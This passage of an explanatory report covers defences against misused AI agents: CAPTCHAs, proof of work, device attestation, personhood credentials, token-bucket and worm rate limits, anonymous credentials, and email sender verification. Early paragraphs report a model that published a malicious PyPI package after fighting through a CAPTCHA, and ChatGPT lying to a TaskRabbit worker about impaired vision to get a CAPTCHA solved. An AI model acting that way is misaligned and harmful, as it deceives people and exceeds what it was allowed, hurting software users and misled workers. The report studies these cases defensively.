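The last two columns cover only five and eight of the ten puzzle types, but that doesn't explain the fall, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed 88.0% on the same eight types when only the answer counted. Checking the process therefore looks promising, but its advantage may not last. These were general agents that nobody had adapted to the checks, and a criminal who meets such a check every day has good reason to adapt an agent to it.

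Liu and colleagues tried to restore the old advantage with 27 new kinds of puzzle, such as counting holes or following an object that is visible only while it moves. People passed 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, passed 5.9%, and its test run cost $3,122. These figures somewhat overstate how hard the puzzles are for software, because the researchers kept a puzzle type only if another model failed at least 70% of the time in a trial. The result shows that researchers could still find puzzles that were easy for people and hard for the models of late 2025, but it is weaker evidence of how long such puzzles would stay hard. A program generates most of the puzzles, which would give a website an endless supply, but an attacker who got hold of the program could also use it to generate practice material.

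In one well-publicised failure, Anthropic asked its Mythos 5 model to break into a test system, and by mistake the model had access to the real internet. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public index of Python software, but first had to open an account and pass a CAPTCHA. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports that hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript deal with the CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of the model going back and forth over which shape was the odd one out until the puzzle expired. The model eventually uploaded the package.

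The two results are compatible because Mythos 5 had to work the puzzle out from screenshots, without a purpose-built tool, while Sivakorn and Gottlieb built a solver for one service. A criminal can give an agent such a solver or an account with a service that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs. An agent might also find help by itself. In a 2023 test, researchers had ChatGPT persuade a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. CAPTCHAs may therefore be more useful against an agent that accidentally ends up somewhere it shouldn't be than against one that a criminal has equipped to solve them.

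As of late 2026, passing an image CAPTCHA is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human. The test still slows down badly equipped bots, and websites that count failed attempts can detect some of them by their repeated failures.

This also weakens hidden scoring, because websites often show a puzzle to visitors with poor scores. Suppose 15,000 of 100,000 visits to a login page come from bots, and the score flags 90% of the bots and 3% of the people. To avoid turning away 2,550 customers, the website shows every flagged visitor an image puzzle. If the 13,500 flagged bots pass it as often as Sivakorn and Gottlieb's solver did, about 12,500 of them get in. Although the scoring was quite accurate, the website has stopped only about 1,000 of the 15,000 bots.

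Scoring may also become less reliable as agents improve. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) expects unusual behaviour to give agents away at first, but suggests that they might in time imitate people convincingly. Many agents are also welcome. A customer may send one to buy shoes, using the customer's own browser and cookies, and a shop that blocks all software loses the sale. Whether a person is operating the browser matters less to such a shop than who is responsible for the agent, which signed agent requests are meant to show.

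### How many websites check at all

Most popular websites seem to let even simple bots reach their homepages. In June 2026, DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the websites, or about 14,000, let all ten through without a block or a challenge. Only 2.4%, or about 500, stopped all ten.

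DataDome profits if website owners find these figures alarming, and nobody has audited the figures. The test also covered only homepages, so the 65.3% doesn't measure the share of websites open to account theft. A shop may let search engines and price-comparison bots read its homepage while guarding its login page closely.

DataDome's data from its customers are more relevant to logins. Requests from AI tools to their login pages rose more than eightfold between January and June 2026, though some of these will have come from people's own assistants. Over the year to June, 15.4% of all requests came from what DataDome classes as bad bots. Credential stuffing made up 6.7% of that bad traffic, and scraping, the bulk copying of a website's content, made up 70.9%. DataDome's customers pay for protection and may well attract more attacks than other websites.

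### Charging for processor time

A website can also make every visitor pay a small price, whether or not the visitor is human. A computational puzzle, or proof of work, does this with processor time. The website sends a random number *r*, and the visitor's browser has to find another number *n* for which

hash(*r*, *n*) begins with *k* zero bits

Since a hash can't be reversed, the browser can only try one *n* after another. It needs 2ᵏ tries on average, so raising *k* by one doubles the work. The website needs only one calculation to check the answer.

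Researchers first proposed such puzzles as a remedy for email spam. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. To illustrate the reasoning with invented figures, suppose that each spam message earns the sender a tenth of a cent on average and that a computer costs 50 cents a day to run. Spam then loses money only if the computer sends fewer than 500 messages a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle would have to take about 173 seconds.

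At that setting, a charity that emails a newsletter to 10,000 members would need 20 computers working all day. A spammer who has hijacked 100,000 home computers could still send 50 million messages a day, without paying for the machines or the electricity. A harder puzzle would reduce that number, but the charity would need proportionally more computers.

Laurie and Clayton made this argument with estimates of real spam. They calculated the difficulty needed to curb spam in two ways, from spammers' profits and from the supply of hijacked computers, and got similar results. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that many legitimate senders couldn't have kept up their normal volume of email at that difficulty, so no single difficulty would have curbed spam without also restricting those senders.

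The idea returned in 2025 with Anubis, a free program that puts a puzzle in front of a website to keep out the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Such a puzzle might take 65,536 tries on average, or about 0.07 seconds on a computer that makes a million tries a second. The browser then gets a cookie and can continue without another puzzle. At that speed, a crawler could solve one puzzle at each of 10,000 websites with about 11 minutes of processor time.

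The price alone is therefore too low to deter an AI company. Even so, operators of several open-source software sites reported that the load on their servers fell after they installed Anubis, probably because many crawlers didn't run scripts or keep cookies as a browser does and so never attempted the puzzle. If so, the benefit would disappear once crawlers were improved, and in August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some had begun to solve the puzzles. These reports aren't controlled comparisons, but they fit the calculation.

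Puzzles that a browser must solve before a page opens do very little against misused agents. An agent that uses an ordinary browser solves them automatically, and the fraction of a second of processor time costs far less than running the AI model. The puzzles also delay people with old phones the most.

### Vouching for the device

Device attestation checks the visitor's hardware instead of the visitor. A chip in the visitor's phone holds a private key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. When a website asks for proof, the chip signs a fresh random number and a statement about the phone, for example that it is a genuine model running approved software. A program on a rented server has no such chip and can't produce the signature. Some versions hide which phone made the request, including those built on Privacy Pass, a protocol for anonymous tokens.

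An attacker then needs real phones, which don't get cheaper as AI improves but may already be cheap enough. If a used phone costs $60 and can be used to verify ten new accounts a day, then over a year it adds less than 2 cents to the cost of each account. Limiting each phone to a few accounts would make attestation more expensive to defeat, but a website can't enforce that limit by itself if the system hides which phone is which. And a genuine phone passes the check whether its owner or an agent is operating it.

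In spring 2026, Google began to require a recent version of its Play Services software on any Android phone used for reCAPTCHA's mobile verification. McNeal (2026) notes in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that this is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS and other versions of Android without Google's software. Holwerda (2026) objects in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services* that the requirement ties access to the web even more closely to two companies' mobile systems. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Doctorow (2026) points out in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that many people choose Android versions without Google's software to block trackers and ads. The check would therefore shut out some of the most privacy-conscious users, who are no more likely to be bots than anyone else.

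Google is also testing a check in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam. CHIP Online's *Google'ın yeni insan doğrulaması ilk testte sınıfta kaldı* (2026) reports that a stock photograph fooled it in early trials. Google may well fix that, but McNeal reports that visitors who can't do the gestures get the visual and audio puzzles instead. Bots can also use that alternative, which people without a webcam or with a disability need.

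### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a more direct test, the personhood credential. It is a type of anonymous credential, a cryptographic proof of a fact about its holder that doesn't reveal who the holder is. A personhood credential proves that the holder is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from the same issuer.

To get a personhood credential, a person goes to an issuer, such as a government agency, with evidence that depends on a step in the physical world. This could be a passport, a tax number or a visit to an office. The issuer checks that it hasn't given this person a credential before and keeps as little information as it can. The credential expires or needs renewal, which limits the use of stolen and borrowed ones.

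The holder's phone can then prove to a website that it has a valid credential without showing the credential itself. In one common design, the phone keeps a secret number *k* that the issuer has certified. For a website with the address *d*, it calculates a pseudonym

*P* = *F*(*k*, *d*)

where *F* is a one-way function. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that *P* comes from a certified secret and tells it nothing else. The same person always has the same *P* at the same website, so the website notices a second sign-up. At another website *P* is completely different. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can connect the two, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

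Under one proposal, several issuers would each give a person at most one credential. If a website accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, nobody can honestly open more than four accounts. Someone who wants 10,000 accounts needs credentials from at least 2,500 people. At an invented price of $20 per person, that would cost $50,000, and a cheaper AI model wouldn't reduce it. Bans would also be more effective, because a banned user couldn't simply return under a new name.

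A credential shows that a person signed up, but not who or what uses the account afterwards, because the holder can let an agent take over. Adler and colleagues accept this and give the example of someone who lets an AI run a romance scam from their one verified dating profile. They argue that one such profile does much less damage than hundreds. They also warn that if websites don't limit how often a credential can be used, "authentication farms" could emerge, where people verify accounts for bots all day. Websites would still have to watch for signs of automation, such as an account that is active around the clock.

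Lending a credential to an AI assistant is sometimes useful. The assistant could prove that a real person stands behind it, and a marketplace could suspend that person's credential if the assistant cheated customers. The marketplace still wouldn't learn the person's name, so it couldn't tell a cheated customer whom to sue.

Credentials don't help against an attacker who doesn't need a new account. An agent can exploit a flaw in a shop's software without signing up, or use a stolen password to get into an account that a real person has already verified. Verified accounts would probably become more valuable to thieves once new ones were hard to get.

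### Exclusion, privacy and power over credentials

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification. Refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find the process confusing. Adler and colleagues reply that websites could ask for credentials only for extra features and leave basic services open to everyone. They add that credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity, if other kinds of issuer accept other evidence. Both replies depend on websites and issuers choosing less convenient options, since a single rule and a single issuer are simpler to run.

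Unlinkable pseudonyms are a good answer to the fear that a government could trace what people write, if the system is built as described. But websites can still track people by their browsers, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that credentials don't fix that. Users may also doubt that they are anonymous, and people who expect to be traced will be careful about what they write even if no one is tracing them. Websites might treat people without a credential as liars or bots. Adler and colleagues defend credentials mainly by arguing that they expect institutions to demand full identity checks if AI-driven deception gets bad enough, which would be much worse for privacy.

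The hardest objection is that issuers could abuse their power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create thousands for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, open-source software, democratic oversight and a choice of issuers. Choice protects users only if websites accept more than one issuer, but every additional issuer lets each person open more accounts. Some governments have already restricted one private scheme, Worldcoin, over its collection of personal data.

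Effective bans also make mistakes more harmful. Today, someone whom a website bans by mistake can open another account. With a personhood credential, they may be unable to return, and if the website is their main place to find work, they could lose much of their income. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask that users be able to find and understand the rules in advance. This helps people avoid breaking a rule by accident, but someone who broke no rule needs an appeal that a person will read.

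## Rate limits, from worm throttling to anonymous credentials

A website that can't tell people from software can still limit how much any one visitor does. A cap set well above what customers need slows credential stuffing without most customers ever noticing. The hard part is working out which requests come from the same visitor.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use an algorithm called the token bucket. The server keeps a count of tokens for each client, and each request uses up one token. When none are left, the server refuses the request or makes it wait. New tokens arrive at a steady refill rate *r* until the count reaches a maximum *B*, the burst size. If a client had *T* tokens after its last request, then *t* seconds later it has

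min(*B*, *T* + *rt*)

Over any period of *t* seconds, it can therefore make at most *B* + *rt* requests.

Suppose a shop sets *B* to 10 and adds one token every six seconds. A customer who opens ten product pages at once gets all of them, and half a minute later has five tokens again. A bot that sends 20 requests a second gets its first ten through in half a second and after that only one every six seconds. In an hour it gets 10 + 600 = 610 answers to 72,000 requests. The burst size helps the customer, whose clicks come in clumps. With *B* at 1, the ten pages would have taken 54 seconds.

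### Caps on password guesses

Rate limits protect an account best when the attacker has to guess blindly. A random six-digit PIN has a million possible values, and software that makes 100 guesses a second would try them all in less than three hours. If the bank allows five wrong guesses and then one more every hour, an attacker gets 5 + 8,760 = 8,765 guesses in the first year, or about a 0.9% chance of finding the PIN.

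Password spraying gets around a cap like this. Suppose the three most common passwords open one account in 200. Someone who tries those three on each of a million accounts gets into 5,000 of them, and no account reaches its fifth wrong guess. Credential stuffing usually needs only one guess per account, so the cap barely affects it. The cap also lets a stranger lock out the owner by guessing wrong on purpose, unless the bank makes an exception for devices the owner has used before.

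The service could cap the total number of logins instead. If customers make 50 attempts a second, an attacker adds 500, and the service accepts 100 of them at random, the attacker still gets about 91 attempts a second, or nearly 8 million a day, and the service turns away four customers in five. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, writes in *Anonymous credentials* (2025) that limits on a login page can help against credential stuffing but make the page worse for everyone else. Websites therefore prefer to limit individual visitors, if they can tell them apart.

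### Slowing down worms

In the early 2000s, engineers tried rate limits against worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. The Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. Williamson (2002) noticed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected computer contacts as many different machines as possible, as fast as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has used recently. Limiting how fast a computer can contact new machines should therefore slow the worm without disrupting the owner's work.

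Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built this limit at Hewlett-Packard. Their program stores the last five addresses a computer has contacted and immediately allows connections to them. Connections to any other address join a queue, and the program releases one address each second. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the program treats the computer as infected with a worm and blocks all further connections.

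The tests used real worms on an isolated laboratory network. The throttle stopped Nimda, a fast worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. A harmless test worm that tried 20 addresses a second lasted 5.4 seconds and made five connections. That time is close to the expected value, since a worm that tries *v* new addresses a second adds *v* − 1 to the queue each second and should fill it in 100/(*v* − 1) seconds. A worm that tries one new address a second or fewer never fills the queue, so the throttle does not stop it.

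Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda among 16 vulnerable computers, ten times for each level of protection. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the computers didn't slow it. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm reached only about half the computers in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it didn't spread. The throttle restricts what leaves a computer but doesn't keep a worm out. Because it mainly protects other people, users have little reason to install it, even though nearly everyone has to install it for it to work.

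### What the simulations added

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, studied worms with a standard model of epidemics. Let *i* be the infected share of the *N* vulnerable computers, and let each infected computer try *v* random addresses a second out of the 2³² that exist. Then

d*i*/d*t* = *βi*(1 − *i*), where *β* = *vN*/2³²

For a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and ten tries a second, *β* is about 3 per hour. While infections are still rare, their number doubles about every 14 minutes, and a worm that starts on one computer reaches half of the vulnerable computers in a little over four hours. If every computer had a throttle that cut *v* from 10 to 1, infections would double every 2.3 hours and the worm would need about 42 hours to reach half. Moore and colleagues agree that Williamson's throttle could make a worm up to ten times slower,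 but stress that its growth would still be exponential.

Installing the throttle on only some computers helps much less. If half the computers had it, infected ones would average 5.5 tries a second, and the worm would spread only 1.8 times more slowly.

Slowing a worm is useful if defenders have a way to stop it in the time gained. Moore and colleagues simulated blocklists of infected addresses and filters that recognise a worm's code, but not rate limits. Even with filters everywhere on the internet, defenders had to switch them on within 18 minutes to contain a worm that made 100 tries a second, and within two minutes for one that made 1,000. So a worm that is ten times slower gives defenders roughly ten times as long. With filters only at the 100 best-connected internet providers, which covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable computers, the faster worms got through the remaining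 gaps. One that made 100 tries a second still infected at least 18% of its potential victims within a day, however quickly the filters started.

These figures come from simulations, but the map of the internet and the list of vulnerable computers came from records of the Code Red outbreak.

### Real traffic and a limit in Windows

The throttle did worse on real traffic. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, ran it on two recordings of connections at a medium-sized internet provider, which covered 404 and 451 active computers. It caught 5 of the 12 infected computers and slowed 84 healthy ones in one recording and 59 in the other. Five of the infected computers had email worms, which don't spread by trying random addresses, but the throttle also missed three of the seven others. One slow worm contacted 526 addresses before the throttle detected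 it.

Schechter and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which gives each computer ten credits. Each new contact uses one credit and adds two if the other machine answers, so a contact that succeeds with probability *θ* changes the balance by 2*θ* − 1 on average. They assumed that healthy computers get an answer 70% of the time and worms 10%. A healthy computer then gains 0.4 credits per contact, while a worm loses 0.8 and runs out after about 12 contacts. Combined with a statistical test for infection, the method found 11 of the 12 infected computers and slowed only computers that the test had also flagged. The test also raised six false alarms and flagged 17 computers running file-sharing programs.

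Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that a worm could escape by carrying a list of machines known to answer. AI agents could do something similar without a prepared list, by reading a company's public records and contacting only the servers that exist.

Other researchers looked for better signs of infection. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005), in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms*, compared several limits on recorded traffic from a sizeable network. Limits based on DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, made the fewest errors. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before they connect, while worms that pick numerical addresses at random don't. Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2008), in *Containment of Network Worms via Per-Process Rate-Limiting*, attributed many errors to applying one limit to a whole computer, which also slows busy but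 legitimate programs. They gave each program its own limit, based on how suspiciously it behaved, and got fewer errors in simulations that used the recorded behaviour of real worms. They still expected rate limits only to slow worms until other defences took over.

Windows XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft released in 2004, limited a computer to ten "half-open" connections at a time, meaning connections it had requested but was still waiting for an answer to. According to the Microsoft documentation quoted in *Nätverksproblem med Windows XP SP2*, Windows queued further attempts and processed them at a fixed rate. Real servers answer quickly, so connections to them soon stop counting toward the limit, but a worm that tries random addresses soon reaches it because most of those addresses never answer.

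EventTracker's *Event Id 4226* reproduces a statement that the Sasser worm of 2004 would have taken much longer to spread if the cap had already been in place. This is a plausible prediction based on the design, not a measurement. The cap also slowed file-sharing programs, and *Maximum Half-Open TCP Connections* explained to users of those programs how to change it. A worm with full control of the computer could presumably have changed it too. By May 2009, Service Pack 2 for Windows Vista turned the cap off by default, according to Microsoft's *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* (2009).

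The worm research applies only partly to AI agents. It supports limiting connections from infected computers that attackers use to reach others, especially when the attack is fast and careless. But someone who runs an agent on their own server won't install a throttle there, and an agent that studies one company for an afternoon may contact fewer new machines than a person reading the news. The websites that receive the requests therefore have to limit them.

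### Scattered attackers and crowded addresses

Websites have usually counted requests by internet address, assuming that one address is roughly one visitor. That assumption fails when an attacker has many addresses. Suppose a shop allows each address ten login attempts a minute, and an attacker rents 50,000 residential proxies and sends one attempt an hour through each. The shop then receives 1.2 million attempts a day, while each address uses only 1/600 of its limit.

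The opposite problem occurs when many people share an address, as VPN customers do. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a common workaround, in which sites raise the limit for addresses they recognise as shared, for example from 10 requests a second to 100. AI platforms make it harder to guess how many people share an address. Cloudflare expects a growing share of traffic to come from agents in a few large data centres, all with the same software and hardware, so browser fingerprints won't distinguish their users either.

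Suppose an AI platform sends its agents' requests from 200 IP addresses, and 20,000 of its users ask for concert tickets in the same hour. If each agent loads 20 pages, every address sends about 33 requests a minute. A limit of ten a minute per address would refuse 70% of these honest requests. If the ticket site raises the limit to 50, a single malicious user of the platform could send about 3,300 more requests a minute across the 200 addresses. When the site notices the attack, it usually blocks the addresses, which also cuts off the 20,000 honest users.

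Web Bot Auth can confirm which platform sent a request, but not which of the platform's users asked for it. Cloudflare doesn't want to extend the protocol to individual users, because websites could then track them across the web. Cloudflare would prefer to limit each user's requests without revealing who the user is.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare argues in a 2026 article that a way of governing access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. It calls this the "rate limit trilemma". The article doesn't define the terms strictly, but decentralised roughly means that no gatekeeper decides who can take part, and accountable means that abuse has lasting consequences for the person responsible.

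The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can come back with a new account. Logging in through an account at another company makes people accountable, but that company learns which sites they visit. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that is both anonymous and accountable, and expects that such a system would need common rules and somebody to enforce them.

Cloudflare supports this claim with examples rather than a proof, and one of the examples is weak. It counts "Log in with" buttons as decentralised, although a few large companies provide most of those logins. The basic reasoning is stronger. As with personhood credentials, each extra issuer loosens the limit. If four issuers each allow a person 100 requests a day, that person can make 400, which a website can probably tolerate. But if anyone can become an issuer and websites have to accept them all,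 an attacker can set up a thousand issuers, and the limit no longer restricts them. This suggests that the trade-off is a matter of degree more than a choice of two out of three.

Deposits don't resolve the trilemma in practice, though someone may yet find a cleverer design that does. A visitor could put down $5 in anonymous digital cash, and the website could keep the money if the visitor attacked it. This would require neither proof of identity nor a central issuer. However, a dishonest website could keep deposits from innocent visitors, and preventing that would take an arbitrator whom both sides trust, who would then be a gatekeeper. Deposits would also burden poor users far more than well-funded attackers.

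Cloudflare considers decentralisation mandatory on the open web but admits that it doesn't fully know how to build a system that achieves it. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against bots and would be an obvious issuer of credentials.

### Privacy Pass

The Privacy Pass protocol already covers part of what Cloudflare wants. An *attester* checks something about the user, an *issuer* signs tokens for users who pass, and the website accepts each token once. For AI agents, the platform could be the attester and let each logged-in user collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour. If the platform allowed too many, the issuer could stop trusting it.

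To get a token, the user's software picks a long random number *k*, called a nullifier, and has the issuer sign it without seeing it. In the most widely used version, the issuer has a public number *e* and a secret number *x* such that (*y*ᵉ)ˣ = *y* for any number *y*. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large public number.

1. The software turns *k* into a number *h* with a hash, picks a random *b* and sends the issuer *h* · *b*ᵉ. Since *b* is random, the issuer learns nothing about *h*.
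2. The issuer raises this to the power *x* and returns the result, which equals *h*ˣ · *b*.
3. The software divides by *b*. This leaves the signature *σ* = *h*ˣ, and the token is the pair (*k*, *σ*).
4. The software later shows the token to a website. The website checks that *σ*ᵉ equals the hash of *k* and that nobody has used *k* there before.

The issuer never saw *k* or *σ*, so it can't recognise the token even if the website sends it a copy. The user can't make extra tokens without *x*, and can't spend the same token twice because the website has kept *k*.

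Cloudflare identifies three drawbacks to using tokens for rate limits. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic when the issuer signs it, so 1,000 requests add about 500 kilobytes. A user also can't safely show the same token to two websites, because the websites could compare tokens and link the visits, so the issuer can't offer "100 requests at each site". Finally, nobody can cancel tokens already issued. If a visitor has 100 tokens and a website recognises an attack from the third, it can refuse that request, but the visitor can still use the other 97.

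### A credential for many visits

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the first two of these problems. The issuer signs a single credential, and the user's software derives up to *N* one-time passes from it for each website. In simplified form, the credential contains a secret *k*, and for visit number *i* to the website with address *d*, the software calculates a tag

*T* = *F*(*k*, *d*, *i*), with *i* from 1 to *N*

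where *F* is a one-way function. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from a secret the issuer has certified. This resembles the pseudonym in a personhood credential, except that the visit number changes the tag each time, so the website can't link one visit to the next. After *N* visits the software has run out of new tags, and the website rejects any it has seen before.

An agent can use many of these passes at once, which helps when a page needs 30 requests to load. But a website still can't cancel the credential, so an attacker can always make all *N* requests.

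Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) make cancellation possible by having the website replace the credential after every use. The credential holds a nullifier *k* and a counter *C* of remaining credits. The agent shows *k* and proves that *C* is large enough without revealing *C*. The website checks that *k* is new, deducts the credits used by the request and signs a replacement with a fresh nullifier and the lower balance, which is still hidden from it. If the website could see balances, it could give one visitor an unusual number of credits, such as 7,391, and recognise them by it next time.

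A shop might give each visitor 20 credits, deduct none for an ordinary page and deduct five for a failed login. An agent comparing prices could then browse all day, while one trying stolen passwords would run out of credits after four failures. If the shop is certain that a request is an attack, it can refuse to issue a replacement credential, which leaves the visitor with none to present. The drawback is that the agent has to wait for each replacement before making its next request.

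Cloudflare suggests combining the two designs. A visitor could use an ARC with *N* = 1 once on each website, which would exchange it for ACT credits. A visitor who wasted the credits couldn't get more from that site with the same ARC, but could still use it on other sites.

Cloudflare also measured how much work each design creates for servers. The table compares the designs with ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, which come in a version that anyone can check with a public key and a faster version that requires the issuer's secret key to check.

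| Server time for 1,000 requests | Issuing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, public-key version | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms |
| Tokens, secret-key version | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms |

The totals are sums of Cloudflare's separate timings. The new credentials move most of the work from the issuer to the website, but each request takes less than two milliseconds of processor time, which is unlikely to be the main obstacle to their use.

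### Keys, standards and use so far

The bigger obstacle is that, in the current designs of both ARC and ACT, checking a credential requires the issuer's private key, and anyone with that key can also create credentials. An issuer will therefore either share the key only with websites it trusts completely or check credentials itself. As a result, a credential from Cloudflare works only at websites that use Cloudflare. This fits the trilemma fairly well, because the designs get anonymity and accountability by giving up much of the decentralisation. Versions that anyone could check with a public key are possible, but they need more computation.

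Cloudflare acknowledges that websites could still link visits by other means, such as cookies or request timing, as they could with personhood credentials.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical rules, has finished standardizing the basic Privacy Pass protocol. Cloudflare has supported Privacy Pass since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide their users' internet addresses from websites. This volume is good evidence that anonymous tokens work at a very large scale, but it doesn't measure how much abuse they prevent.

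ARC and ACT are much less mature. In October 2025 the IETF's Privacy Pass group was still discussing both, and Cloudflare had a demonstration in which an agent received three credits and spent them to view a pizza menu. In April 2026 Cloudflare said it was helping to develop and explore both designs, but gave usage figures only for the older tokens.

How well such a limit would work against misused agents depends on the size of the allowance and the price of another account. Suppose an account on an AI platform costs $20 a month. If each account can make 100 login attempts an hour at one shop, the attacker who wants to make 1.2 million attempts a day there needs 500 accounts, which cost $10,000 a month, or about 0.03 cents per attempt. If each account can make only five attempts a day, the attacker needs 240,000 accounts, which cost $4.8 million a month. A limit loose enough for browsing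 is therefore far too loose for logins, and even a strict limit fails if the platform gives out free accounts or the attacker steals them.

The shop also has to decide how to treat visitors without a credential. Someone who runs a downloaded model or uses an unusual browser has no AI platform to vouch for them. If the shop applies its old per-address limits to these visitors, attackers will come without credentials too. If it turns them away, it fails Cloudflare's test for any new scheme, which is that people anywhere should be able to build their own device and browser and still use the web. As a compromise, the shop could let visitors without credentials share a small allowance for logins. They could use the shop normally on most days but might have to wait during an attack.

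## What email and telephone networks show about verifying senders

A website that turns away visitors without a credential also loses honest customers, especially at first, when few people have one. Email and telephone networks have struggled with this problem for years. Both originally let senders identify themselves without any check, so a spammer could put any address in an email's "From" line and a fraudster could make any number appear on a victim's phone. Engineers later added ways to verify the address or number, and the results are the closest thing to a large trial of sender verification on an open network.

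### How an email proves where it came from

The three main standards for verifying email senders are SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They all use DNS, where only the owner of a domain can publish records for it. Suppose a shop with the domain shop.example pays a mailing company to send an order confirmation to a Gmail user.

1. The mailing company's server adds a DKIM signature, which covers the text and the visible "From" address. It signs with a private key, and the shop has published the matching public key in its DNS records.
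2. The server connects to Gmail and gives a return address for undeliverable mail, in this case one at mailer.example. Gmail looks up the SPF record of mailer.example, which lists the internet addresses that may send its mail, and finds the server there. SPF passes.
3. Gmail fetches the shop's public key and checks the signature. DKIM passes too, so nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.
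4. Gmail applies DMARC, which compares the verified domains with the "From" address that the customer will see, orders@shop.example.

*Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) gives the rule for passing DMARC:

(SPF passes and is aligned) or (DKIM passes and is aligned)

"Aligned" means that the verified domain matches the one in the visible address. Here the SPF result is for mailer.example, so it isn't aligned, but the DKIM result is, so the message passes. Accepting either result also helps with forwarded mail, because a forwarding server usually isn't on the original sender's SPF list, but the DKIM signature still verifies if the server leaves the message unchanged.

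Suppose a fraudster sends a fake confirmation with the same "From" address. The fraudster owns crook.example and uses it for both the return address and the signature, so SPF and DKIM both pass. DMARC still fails, because crook.example doesn't match shop.example, the domain in the "From" address. Gmail then looks up the shop's published policy. The shop can request no special treatment ("none"), ask Gmail to treat the message as suspicious ("quarantine"), or ask Gmail to refuse it ("reject"). The shop can also receive reports of failures, which help it find its own forgotten mail systems before it chooses a strict policy.

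### Slow adoption, then a deadline

The first SPF specification dates from 2006 and DMARC from 2012. In January 2017, 47.7% of the million most popular domains had an SPF record, but only 3.1% had a DMARC record, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). About three-quarters of those DMARC records had the policy "none". *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a later scan, probably done before the 2024 rules described below, that found SPF on 60.2% of the top million.

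Adoption was much lower among domains in general. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) checked 251 million domains and found SPF records on 31.37%. Many of the rest may never send email, but fraudsters can still forge email from them unless their owners publish a record that forbids all sending. About half of the DMARC records had the policy "none".

Progress was slow partly because domain owners gained little from verification while recipients still accepted unverified mail. Google began to change this in 2022, when it required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages.

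In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, to start in February 2024. Google applied them to anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders*, bulk senders had to use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. A DMARC policy of "none" was enough, so senders had to identify themselves but did not have to ask receiving servers to reject forgeries.

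The companies tightened enforcement gradually. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail slows mail from senders that miss a requirement and returns temporary error messages identifying the requirement. Both companies were to start rejecting a percentage of noncompliant mail by April 2024 and then raise that percentage, according to Webex.

According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following best practice. If Google measured this fall in the same way as the earlier 75% fall, about 9% of the original unauthenticated volume was left. Valimail, which sells email authentication, also counted 2.5 million domains that set up authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024.

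These changes in sender behavior are large, but they don't measure how much less spam or fraud people received. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so 265 billion is about 18 days' worth. Some of the missing messages were also probably harmless mail from badly configured senders.

### Spammers with verified names

A spammer can buy a domain, publish the right records and pass every check. DMARC stops them from using shop.example, but it doesn't stop them from registering shop-orders.example and signing their mail correctly. It also doesn't help when someone sends fraud from a hijacked mailbox, because the mail comes from the domain shown in the sender's address.

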